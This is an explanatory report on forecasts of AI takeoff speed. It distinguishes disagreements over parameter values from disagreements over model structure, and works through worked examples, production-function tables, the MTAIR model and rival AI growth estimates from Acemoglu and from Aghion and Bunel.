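# Parameter disagreement and structural disagreement in forecasts of AI takeoff

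## Takeoff forecasts and two ways to disagree about them

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human-level ability to AI of far greater ability and economic effect. A takeoff forecast predicts how long that transition will last, or how fast ability and output will grow during it. Serious forecasts range from days to many decades, and some people who follow AI closely expect no takeoff at all.

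Most of the debate over AI takeoff is between two camps. Forecasters in the first build models in which AI takes over a growing share of work, including the research that produces better AI, and many of them conclude that the transition will take a few years or less. In the second, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that deployment and institutions will set the pace of AI's effects, as they did with electricity. The source of the disagreement is harder to identify. The camps may be forecasting different things. If they are forecasting the same thing, they can still disagree about the numbers that go into a model or about whether the model describes the world at all.

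### Ability, output and dates

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, AI that substantially exceeds people in virtually every cognitive domain. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe his scale in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. A takeoff is slow if it lasts decades to centuries, moderate if it lasts months to years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

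Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also defines takeoff by AI's abilities but covers an earlier period. Davidson's takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. ("Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work for AI within a year if they made it a priority.) In the simulation runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted about three years. One run in ten took less than ten months, and one in ten took more than twelve years. Davidson's takeoff therefore ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Davidson's best guess is that Bostrom's takeoff would last less than a year.

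Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used economic output instead. By his definition, quoted in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent now, and the shortest doubling in the historical series Davidson uses took 15 years. Davidson turns the definition into a ratio by dividing each doubling time by the next one. If successive doublings took 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Every doubling since 1913 has had a ratio below 2.

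AI's ability and economic output can grow at different rates. In Davidson's growth model, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) rises only about fourfold if the supply of cognitive labour grows without limit while the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed. Regulation and safety concerns could hold output back too, perhaps for decades after the ability exists. Output may also accelerate faster than ability if organisations adopt more advanced AI with shorter delays. Davidson thinks the economic version of the question probably matters more, but that his framework is less reliable for answering it.

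A timeline is a separate forecast of when human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), will arrive. Timelines and takeoff speeds are not fully independent. In Davidson's model, if AGI is easy to build, it comes sooner and the climb towards it is also shorter. But someone can expect AGI soon without expecting a fast takeoff, especially a fast economic one. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right.

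Many people hold that combination. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 61 percent probability to scenarios in which AI by 2030 can at least run semi-autonomous laboratories and finish coding tasks that take a person five days. They still expected the American economy to grow at about 2.5 percent a year to 2050, close to its historical trend. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas go further on ability. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they write that the explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, largely agrees with them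 about ability but disagrees about output, and has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent.

Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of AI timelines, suspects that this pattern explains much of the wider debate about AI risk. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she argues that many people who worry little about extreme risks now expect AGI very soon but expect it to take very long for AI to transform the real world. She proposes a measure that avoids both GDP and test scores. It assumes that AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and counts how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in one calendar year. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in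 months or less. On the view that specialists call slow, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. She thinks many sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

Loose definitions make these disagreements worse. Cotra notes that people with timelines of only a year or two tend to mean something milder by "AGI" than others do, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is. Surveys have the same problem. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap is time for deployment, which full automation requires in addition to ability. But part of it must come from the wording, since Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing can move the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

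### Growth figures and total factor productivity

Published forecasts differ most about output. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports forecasts that AI will add anywhere from about 0.1 to about 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. After ten years, an economy growing at 2.1 percent a year would be about a fifth larger, while one growing at 30 percent would be nearly fourteen times its starting size.

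At least one figure in that range differs from what its author expects. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a collection of such forecasts, quotes Ege Erdil, lead author of the model behind the 30 percent, as saying he does not personally predict that rate for the United States over the next ten years. The model produces it for some reasonable inputs, but he expects such growth later and allows that the model may be wrong.

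The figures also don't all measure the same thing. Many of the lower ones refer to total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If a bakery keeps the same bakers, hours and ovens but bakes 2 percent more bread because someone has found a better way to organise the shift, its total factor productivity rises by 2 percent. Hiring another baker and buying another oven would also increase output, but might not raise total factor productivity. Economists estimate growth in total factor productivity across the economy by subtracting the contribution of more labour and capital from total growth.

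The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that American total factor productivity grew by about 2 percent a year in the period after the Second World War, and that this growth rate rose by 0.6 percentage points during the computer boom of the late 1990s. An extra half a point a year from AI would therefore be large by historical standards, though very small compared with 30 percent.

A gain in total factor productivity usually raises output by more than its own size, because firms invest more when each machine and worker yields more. In 2024, economists at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker. Cunningham includes this estimate. The conversion between the two measures matters when comparing forecasts, but it is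 a factor of about one and a half, which is too small to explain a gap of several hundredfold. The other common mistake, comparing a ten-year total with a yearly rate, cannot explain a gap that large either.

### The same formula with other numbers, and another formula

Once everyone is forecasting the same outcome in the same units, two kinds of disagreement remain. A small invented case shows the difference. Ana, Ben and Chloe are forecasting when world output will first grow by 20 percent in a year. Ana and Ben both use this formula:

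time to the outcome = remaining doublings × time per doubling

Each forecast counts doublings in a measure of AI ability. Here the measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose it is now 16 hours. Ana thinks growth will reach 20 percent once AI can carry out projects that would take one person about two years, which is 8 doublings away. She expects a doubling every 4 months, so her forecast is 32 months. Ben thinks AI will have to carry out projects that would take one person about 33 years, which is 12 doublings away. He expects a doubling every 7 months, so his forecast is 84 months.

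Ben's 7 months is roughly the pace that Sarma and colleagues report for measured time horizons between 2019 and 2025. They add that more recent data suggest an acceleration, which gives Ana's faster figure some support.

Chloe rejects the formula. She may accept every measurement that Ana and Ben cite, and even expect the doublings to continue, but she denies that they lead to 20 percent growth. She thinks growth depends on how quickly hospitals, building firms and ministries change the way they work, and that a longer time horizon does not speed up those changes. She therefore cannot say how many doublings remain before growth reaches 20 percent.

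In this report, a framework is the set of quantities and causal links that a forecaster uses to get from assumptions to a forecast. Ana and Ben have a parameter disagreement because they accept the same framework but give its quantities different values. Chloe has a structural disagreement with them because she has a different view of which quantities matter and how they are linked.

Ana and Ben can calculate how each parameter affects the 52-month gap between their forecasts. If Ben adopted Ana's time per doubling, he would forecast 48 months and the gap would shrink to 16. If he instead kept his own time per doubling and adopted her number of doublings, he would forecast 56 months and the gap would shrink to 24. They can't break down their disagreement with Chloe this way, and the date she forecasts doesn't show how far her reasoning differs from theirs. She could expect 20 percent growth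 in exactly 84 months, as Ben does, while sharing almost none of his reasoning.

The size of a gap is an equally poor guide. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, use a similar formula. He divides the distance AI still has to cover, measured in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithm quality), by the speed at which effective compute grows. He counts both in factors of ten.

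| Davidson's case | Distance (factors of ten) | Speed (factors of ten a year) | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | about 1 | about 2 | about half a year |
| Median | about 3.5 | about 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | about 8 | about 0.5 | about 16 years |

That is a 32-fold spread from one author using one formula. The slides also list the framework's limitations, including its assumption that AI is deployed as soon as it is developed. Someone who thinks as Chloe does would consider the delay between the two most of the subject, and no choice of values for distance and speed can add it to the framework.

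Commentators on the real debate have offered both explanations. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes takeoff speed as the "one parameter" beneath a huge range of disagreements about AI. The AI Frontiers article attributes the spread in growth forecasts to disputes about mechanisms: which tasks AI can take over, how far institutions slow its adoption, and whether it can automate innovation. These descriptions are compatible because takeoff speed is an output of a forecaster's framework, and two forecasters can reach different speeds either by using different numbers or by reasoning from different causes.

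So it remains open which kind of disagreement accounts for more of the spread and, more practically, how each kind could be settled. A trustworthy measurement of the time per doubling would bring Ana's and Ben's forecasts closer together within the year. Chloe could accept the same measurement without changing her forecast. To persuade her, Ana and Ben would need evidence that the doublings affect growth.

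## How to tell a difference of values from a difference of structure

Any forecast that comes out of a model has the form

Y = f(θ)

Y is the outcome to forecast, such as the number of months until world output grows by 20 percent in a year. θ (theta) is the set of input values. The structure, f, is the forecaster's framework written as a rule for turning those values into a forecast. Ana's θ is 8 doublings and 4 months per doubling, and her f multiplies the two numbers, so her Y is 32 months.

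In this notation, a parameter disagreement is between f(θ₁) and f(θ₂), and a structural disagreement is between f and a different function, g. Two forecasts can differ in both ways. For example, Ben could accept Chloe's function and still disagree with her about how long hospitals take.

These definitions are exact, but few people with views about takeoff publish their f. Someone who says that regulation will slow AI down may mean that a parameter already in the model has a low value, or that the model lacks a term.

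### Three working tests

Three questions help to tell whether a disagreement is about parameter values or about structure. They are this report's own rules of thumb, not an established method.

If no admissible values let one forecaster's model reproduce another's forecast, the two differ about structure. A value is admissible if the forecaster could hold it without contradicting evidence she accepts. Ana can reproduce Ben's 84 months with 12 doublings of 7 months each. Suppose Chloe expects 20 percent growth to arrive in 40 years, or 480 months. Even at 7 months per doubling, Ana would need nearly 70 doublings to match that, and the project that AI had to complete would then take one person far longer than the age of the universe. Ana has no admissible values that produce Chloe's forecast, so they must differ about structure.

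A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because Chloe could reach Ben's 84 months by different reasoning. Asking for several conditional forecasts instead of one date helps show whether their reasoning differs. If the time per doubling halved, Ben's forecast would fall from 84 months to 42, but Chloe's would not change. No value Ben could choose would make his formula give the same forecast in both cases.

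*Does the value mean the same thing to both?* Ana might measure time horizons at a 50 percent success rate and Ben at 80 percent, in which case they should agree on one rate before they argue. They might also differ, more subtly, about what kind of parameter it is. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes physical parameters, such as climate sensitivity, which have a meaning in the real system, from tuning parameters, which modellers use only to build the model. Ana may regard 4 months as a fact about how AI research works, while Ben regards 7 months as whatever number makes the line fit the old data points. Both numbers go in the same place in the formula, but only Ana has a reason to expect hers to hold when conditions change.

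*Would the same observation lead both people to revise their forecasts in the same direction?* If new measurements showed a doubling every 3 months, Ana and Ben would both bring their forecasts forward and Chloe would not. This test works only if the observation lies outside the range between Ana's and Ben's values. A measured doubling time of 5.5 months would raise Ana's forecast to 44 months and lower Ben's to 66, bringing the two closer together, as should happen when people share a formula.

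Suppose AI systems take over a much larger share of AI research. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will probably move their forecast date earlier. But Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation may simply be the next step needed to keep progress at its present pace. A forecaster who thinks so could leave the date unchanged, or even move it later because progress now needs so much more help. The two forecasters disagree about how automation affects progress, so a better measurement of automation won't settle their disagreement.

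### A hard case: bottlenecks

"Bottlenecks will slow everything" sounds like a structural objection. Sarma and colleagues describe one such view, in which a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from truly superintelligent AI. Algorithmic progress may run into diminishing returns, or research may be limited by hardware, data or theoretical insight, none of which AI can easily produce faster. Critics reply that very capable systems would find ways around the apparent bottlenecks.

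Economists have a standard way to write this argument down. The constant-elasticity production function combines two inputs, here AI labour (A) and human input (H), into output (Y). With equal weights on the two it is

Y = [½A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, each unit of one input needs a matching unit of the other, as a left shoe needs a right shoe. At infinity, the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is their average. The formula is undefined at exactly 1, but as σ approaches 1, output approaches √(A × H).

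When A and H both equal 1, Y is also 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the inner exponent is −1. Multiplying AI labour by 100 while holding the human input fixed then raises output to 1/(½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1) = 1/0.505, or 1.98, which is slightly less than double. The table gives the same calculation for other elasticities and smaller increases in AI labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 2 times the AI labour | With 10 times | With 100 times | Ceiling, however much AI |
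|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |

When the elasticity is below 1, adding machines can raise output only up to a ceiling. Wossnig (2026) notes this limit on potential output in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, which uses a function of this family to model an automating economy. The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, rising from double the original output at 0.5 to sixteen times at 0.8.

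So this disagreement, which sounded structural, is about the value of a parameter. The person who expects bottlenecks thinks σ is well below 1, and the critic who expects AI to get around them thinks it is higher. Either can reproduce the other's forecast by changing only σ. Both would also revise their estimates of σ in the same direction if, for example, a company multiplied its AI labour by ten, kept its staff and found that output had quadrupled.

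The table also suggests why this particular parameter disagreement could last. With twice the AI labour, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 give outputs of 1.33 and 1.46, a difference of less than 10 percent that ordinary noise in company accounts could hide. With a hundred times the AI labour they differ by a factor of 15. People can agree about everything they have seen so far and still expect very different things from the next factor of fifty. (Economists do have estimates of the elasticity between computing power and researchers, which come up below with the task-automation models.)

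Anyone who argues from bottlenecks also has to say how much of the work the bottlenecks affect. In Wossnig's version of the function, the weights depend on the share of tasks that machines perform, and equal weights correspond to a share of one half. If the share rises to nine tenths and the elasticity stays at 0.5, the same hundredfold increase multiplies output by about 45 instead of 1.98, because all the human input can go to the remaining tenth of the tasks. If machines perform every task, the human bottleneck disappears.

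Some bottlenecks don't fit into the function. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, the bottleneck is the wait itself, not a quantity of human labour for which AI is a poor substitute, so no value of σ represents it. Two people also need elasticities between different inputs if one is thinking of laboratory equipment and the other of the hours of skilled staff. The function's constant elasticity is a structural assumption too. A critic who thinks that AI will become a better substitute for people as it improves expects σ to change, and would need a rule for how it changes.

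### Can every structural dispute become a parameter?

The bottleneck example suggests that, given two rival models, one can build a larger model that contains both as special cases and then argue about its settings. This is called nesting. An economist who multiplies inputs together and one who adds them up are both using the production function above, with σ at 1 and at infinity, though their models seem to have different structures. In Wossnig's simulation, the setting is the share of AI intellectual property that foreigners own. At one end the model describes a country such as the United States, which keeps the income from AI, and at the other a country such as Britain, which pays it abroad.

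Even Ana and Chloe can be nested. Suppose that 20 percent growth needs both capable AI and reorganised institutions, so that it arrives at the later of two dates:

- doublings × time per doubling
- time to reorganise − (doublings × months that each doubling saves)

Ana keeps her 8 doublings of 4 months. She thinks hospitals and ministries would need 60 months to reorganise by themselves, but that each doubling of AI's abilities saves 6 months, so the 8 doublings leave 12. The later of the two dates is still 32 months. Chloe puts in 480 months for reorganisation and zero for the saving, and gets 480. Her claim that longer time horizons don't speed up institutions looked like the denial of a causal link, but it is now a coefficient of zero. The argument is that one can write any missing link as a zero, so structural disagreement is only parameter disagreement that nobody has written down properly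 yet.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project attempted this for the whole debate about catastrophic risks from AI, starting from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a first software version that accepts probability estimates. The part on takeoff, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, covers the transition from AI that can do almost all economically relevant information work to AI far beyond that. It summarizes the positions of the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and an unnamed sceptic as different outputs of one model.

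| Output of the model | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI's improvement of AI become explosive? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Is there a sudden jump around human level, apart from self-improvement? | yes | no | no | no |
| How does the economy then grow? | ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | ever faster, with doublings of about a year on the way | doubling in weeks to months | doubling in years or longer |
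| Do many comparable systems share the ability? | no | yes | yes | yes |

The model derives its outputs from answers to narrower questions. Once AI reaches roughly human level, the model produces an explosion through software if improvements don't become steeply harder, if there is no ceiling just above human ability, and if further progress depends mainly on earlier gains in intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. An explosion can also come through hardware, if AI designs better chips, which then run more AI. If there is an explosion, the model assumes that economic growth accelerates along with ability. If there isn't, growth settles at a new steady rate, which the project bases largely on how much growth sped up at the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

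This helps with some of the disagreements. Someone who thinks slow physical experiments will hold AI research back no longer has to reject the model, because they can express that view as a parameter value. Yudkowsky and Christiano can see that, on the project's reading, they agree about the intelligence explosion but disagree about a sudden jump in capabilities.

### Where nesting runs into trouble

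A larger model helps only if both sides accept it, and people who build models tend to start from the structure they know. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats intelligence, ability and economic usefulness as roughly one quantity, and assumes that AI's practical effect on the economy grows roughly in step with it. Chloe disputes that link. The project's wide uncertainty leaves room for slow adoption. According to the project's own comments, the part on economic growth needs much more detail, since politics, regulation and the rising relative cost of services that are hard to automate could bring long delays or stagnation. But the starting point is already far from Chloe's view. Even without an explosion, the precedent of the two revolutions alone suggests an economy that doubles in perhaps days to weeks, so a sceptic has to start from that estimate and argue for slower growth.

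People can also interpret the model's settings differently. One question in the model is whether AI with slightly too little computing power would be much less capable than AI with enough. In a deliberately cartoonish example from the project's comments, more computing power raises a language model's score on some test from 99 to 99.9 percent. The weaker system can do little more than write news articles, while the stronger one can plan a year ahead and run companies. Two people could agree on all of this and still give opposite answers if one judges capability by the test score and the other by what the systems can do.

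Another parameter is the number of fundamental breakthroughs that remain, but the project hadn't settled how to define a breakthrough. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of four areas where breakthroughs are still necessary, and says that each of Russell's breakthroughs might amount to a series of the smaller ones the project had been counting.

Forecasters who agree on a nested model can also disagree about causes. The arrows in the project's model stand for probabilistic influence, which is not necessarily causal. For example, short timelines count as evidence that few breakthroughs remain, although having few breakthroughs left would be the cause of the short timelines. Two forecasters could therefore accept all the arrows and still disagree about what would happen if a government intervened.

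There is a cheap way to nest any two models, which is to take a weighted average:

Y = w × (Ana's forecast) + (1 − w) × (Chloe's forecast)

Now the whole dispute is about the single number w. Ana sets it at 0.95 and Chloe at 0.05, so formally they have a parameter disagreement. But w only records how much each of them trusts the two models, not why, and measurements of AI or of hospitals can inform it only through the two models it was supposed to unite. At a weight of one half, the forecast is 256 months, which neither of them expects. A person who must act before the dispute is over may still need such a weight, though Narayanan and Kapoor object even to that use when the models belong to different worldviews. The weight doesn't help anyone understand the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to study the models of technological change behind the forecasts instead of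 treating the forecasts as data points to average.

The remaining objection applies even to a nested model that everyone accepts. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised how governments used statistical models to compare policies. The values in those models came from data on how people had behaved under the old policies, and people might behave differently under new ones. In the usual example, high inflation went with low unemployment in some older data. But if a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the old relation no longer holds.

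Takeoff is a clear case of a change of regime. Sarma and colleagues report that people who expect AI to spread fast use an argument of this kind against the historical record: past technologies could not solve the problems of their own deployment, but future AI perhaps could. If they are right, Chloe's 480 months describes conditions that are about to end. But the argument applies to Ana's numbers too. Her 4 months per doubling comes from years in which people did most of the research, and it may not hold after a change in who does the work or what limits it. The Lucas critique shows that old values may fail, but not whether they will prove too high or too low.

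Letting the values change as AI improves, as the months saved per doubling do in a crude way for Ana, doesn't resolve this. It requires a rule for how the values change, and that rule is part of the structure, so Ana and Chloe still have a structural disagreement.

### Writing down that a model is wrong

Nesting needs a rival model to nest. Often a forecaster has only the suspicion that the existing model is wrong in form, and nothing to put in its place. Statisticians who work with computer simulations of physical systems have a notation for that situation, which goes back to Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. In the version that Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, gives, it is

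true outcome(x) = f(x, θ*) + δ(x)

Here x stands for the conditions, such as a date or a temperature, and θ* for the true values. The last term, δ (delta), is the model discrepancy, the error that remains when all the model's values are right. Correcting θ would remove an error in the values but leave an error of structure in δ. Actual measurements also contain some random noise.

Before this, modellers usually adjusted the values until the model fitted the data, then predicted with the fitted values as if the model had no other errors. Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate the values and the discrepancy together. They begin with a probability distribution over the possible shapes of δ, usually one that favours smooth curves, and update it on the data. This gives a corrected prediction that allows for error in the model itself. One of their examples uses measurements from a nuclear radiation release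 at Tomsk.

This approach is attractive for takeoff because a sceptic could accept Ana's formula as a rough guide and use δ to represent their doubts. Ana thinks δ is close to zero throughout, while Chloe thinks it is small now but will become enormous when AI leaves the laboratory.

Forecasters often cannot tell from the data which of the two kinds of error they have made. Suppose Ana expected her first three doublings to take 12 months, but they take 15. She could conclude that her formula is right but each doubling takes 5 months. Or she could keep her estimate of 4 months per doubling and attribute the extra 3 months to δ, perhaps because a data centre opened late. Both accounts fit the total. On the first, her forecast for all 8 doublings is 40 months. On the second, it is 35 months if the delay was a single accident, and 40 if similar problems delay every doubling by a month.

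This result extends beyond the example. As Li and Xiong explain, if the shape of δ is unrestricted, then for any parameter values there is some discrepancy that makes the model fit exactly. That is also the best answer to the claim that every structural dispute can become a parameter. A model with an unrestricted δ does contain every rival, including Chloe's, but only because it is compatible with any outcome.

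More data of the same kind may not help. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), Kennedy and O'Hagan's method is still widely considered the gold standard for prediction within the range of the data. But the analyst's initial assumptions about δ can keep affecting the estimated values no matter how much data is added. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) cites 2014 work by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, which found that the estimates are biased when a model errs systematically, and that the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the error beforehand.

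Every takeoff forecast predicts beyond the data, which is harder still but sometimes possible. Li and Xiong apply their own method to mirrors for chip-making machines, and report accurate predictions at temperatures far above those in the data they fitted. The method works because they restrict the discrepancy δ in advance. They fix its average over chosen ranges of conditions, at zero if they know nothing better, and limit how it can vary with the values. Engineers can then heat a mirror to check whether the assumption was reasonable. Ana and Chloe would first have to agree on where the formula is right on average, and they disagree about whether it is right on average in the years after AI leaves the laboratory.

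## Acemoglu's growth estimate, with other inputs and with another structure

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, made one of the lowest published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) calculates it with a one-line formula. Some economists have put their own numbers into that formula. Others have started from the same idea, that work consists of tasks and machines take over some of them, and built a different model. Their forecasts show the effect of changing the values, and then of changing the structure.

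### A share of tasks times a saving

Acemoglu forecasts how much AI will raise total factor productivity over ten years:

productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

This is a version of Hulten's theorem, which describes how an improvement in one part of an economy adds to the whole. Suppose a country's yearly output costs 100 dollars to produce, and 5 of those dollars pay for bookkeeping. If new software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20 percent, the same output costs 99 dollars. The country can use the saved dollar to produce about 1 percent more, which is bookkeeping's 5 percent share of costs times the 20 percent saving.

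Firms will also rearrange their work once bookkeeping is cheaper, perhaps by keeping more detailed accounts. The theorem leaves this out, but the simple product is still nearly exact for small improvements if firms were already using their resources in the best way, because a small shift from one use to another then gains almost nothing.

The economists Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, list the values that Acemoglu used. AI can help with tasks worth 19.9 percent of GDP, and using it will be profitable in 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent of GDP. In these tasks AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent. Labour makes up 57 percent of the total cost, so the total falls by 15.4 percent. The gain is

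0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071

That is 0.71 percent over the whole ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. A later version of the paper gives 0.66 percent.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the measured savings come from tasks that are easy to learn. Transcribing audio, for example, involves simple steps, and anyone can check the result. Diagnosing a patient's cough, an example from AI Frontiers, depends much more on context, and there is often no clear record of success for AI to learn from. Allowing for hard tasks lowers his estimate to about half a percent.

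Because the share of tasks is so small, leaving out the rearrangement of work changes the estimate little here. The exact gain is 0.74 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and 0.84 percent if it is 2. But if AI cut the cost of half of all work by 90 percent, the simple product would be 45 percent, while the exact gain would be 131 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 450 percent at an elasticity of 2. The formula is therefore unsuitable for an economy that AI transforms, whatever values go into it.

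### The same formula with Aghion and Bunel's values

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and changed three of its four inputs. The last column of the table shows the ten-year gain as each of their values in turn replaces Acemoglu's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can help with | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.1% |
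| Share of those in which AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.8% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1 | 6.8% |

Their result is 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. The formula gives between 0.07 and 1.24 points across the range of input values they consider reasonable.

The largest change is in the first input. Acemoglu took his figure from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether language models could significantly reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel prefer a figure from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who started from the abilities that jobs require. The Pizzinelli study counts tasks without weighting them by their share of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume this makes little difference.

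For the second input, Acemoglu used a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who found that AI would pay for itself in 23 percent of the relevant tasks at current costs. Aghion and Bunel object that costs will fall over ten years. The share rises to about 50 percent if costs fall by 22 percent a year, a recent estimate for computing, and to about 80 percent if they fall by 50 percent a year.

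The third input depends on which experiments are averaged. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of a 14 percent gain among customer service staff and a 40 percent gain among analysts. The customer service staff improved further after their first month with the AI assistant, so Aghion and Bunel count that group's gain as 25 percent. They also add an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow.

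Their case is strongest on the second input, since it is hard to defend an assumption that AI will get no cheaper in a decade. It is weaker on the first. A broad count of tasks that AI can help with probably includes many in which it helps only a little, but the savings come from experiments in which it helped a lot, so multiplying the two may overstate the gain. This is still a clear parameter disagreement. Either side can reproduce the other's forecast by using the other's inputs, and the table shows how much of the gap each input explains.

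Other forecasters have used the formula or something close to it. Cunningham describes an estimate by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, of a 1.5 percent gain by 2035. It keeps Acemoglu's 23 percent but assumes AI can affect about twice as much of the economy. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's forecast with one that Anthropic made from records of how people use its Claude models. Anthropic used the same accounting framework and got 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. That may be too high for the whole economy, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with.

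The OECD economists also change the structure a little, adding two effects to a multiplication like Acemoglu's. Cheaper output from one industry lowers costs in the industries that buy from it, which raises the total gain. Industries that AI hardly improves can also grow as a share of the economy, which lowers the gain. A newer version of their paper, whose abstract himaginary (2025) quotes in the Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?*, raises their range for total factor productivity growth from 0.25–0.6 to 0.3–0.9 percentage points a year.

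### An estimate from electricity and computers

Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect from the growth that accompanied earlier technologies, without using tasks or savings. In Europe, growth in output per worker rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in the 1920s, when factories reorganised around electricity. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent a year when computers and the internet spread after 1995. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year. If it matches computers and the internet, it will add 0.8.

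Their two estimates are close. Multiplying 0.68 by 1.5, to convert total factor productivity into output per worker, gives about 1 point a year. But the estimates rest on different reasoning. If AI turned out to save 60 percent of labour costs instead of 40, the first estimate would rise by half and the second would not change. The second depends on whether AI resembles electricity, which the formula has no input for.

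The analogy also implies a delay before the gains arrive. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a central shaft. The large gains came roughly thirty years after the invention, once each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the floor as they liked. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's gains should begin about now. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put them in the 2050s.

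### Korinek and Suh's ladder of tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also divide work into tasks, but they model automation through to completion. Their tasks are much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, involves recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' expressions. Each task has a level of complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to perform it. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level, and only people can do the rest. That level rises exponentially, as computing power has.

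The long-run result depends on how tasks are distributed over the levels. If the distribution is bounded, there is a hardest task that people do, and machines can do it by some definite date. If it is unbounded, people always have some harder work that machines can't do.

The production function shows why this matters for growth. Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. As long as labour is scarce, output is then

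Y = A / (a²/K + h²/L)

Here, a is the share of tasks that machines can do, h is the share that only people can do, K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. At this elasticity, output has a ceiling of A × L / h², so halving h quadruples the ceiling. In the business-as-usual scenario, which has an unbounded distribution, h shrinks by 1 percent a year, so the ceiling rises by about 2 percent a year and output grows at about the same rate.

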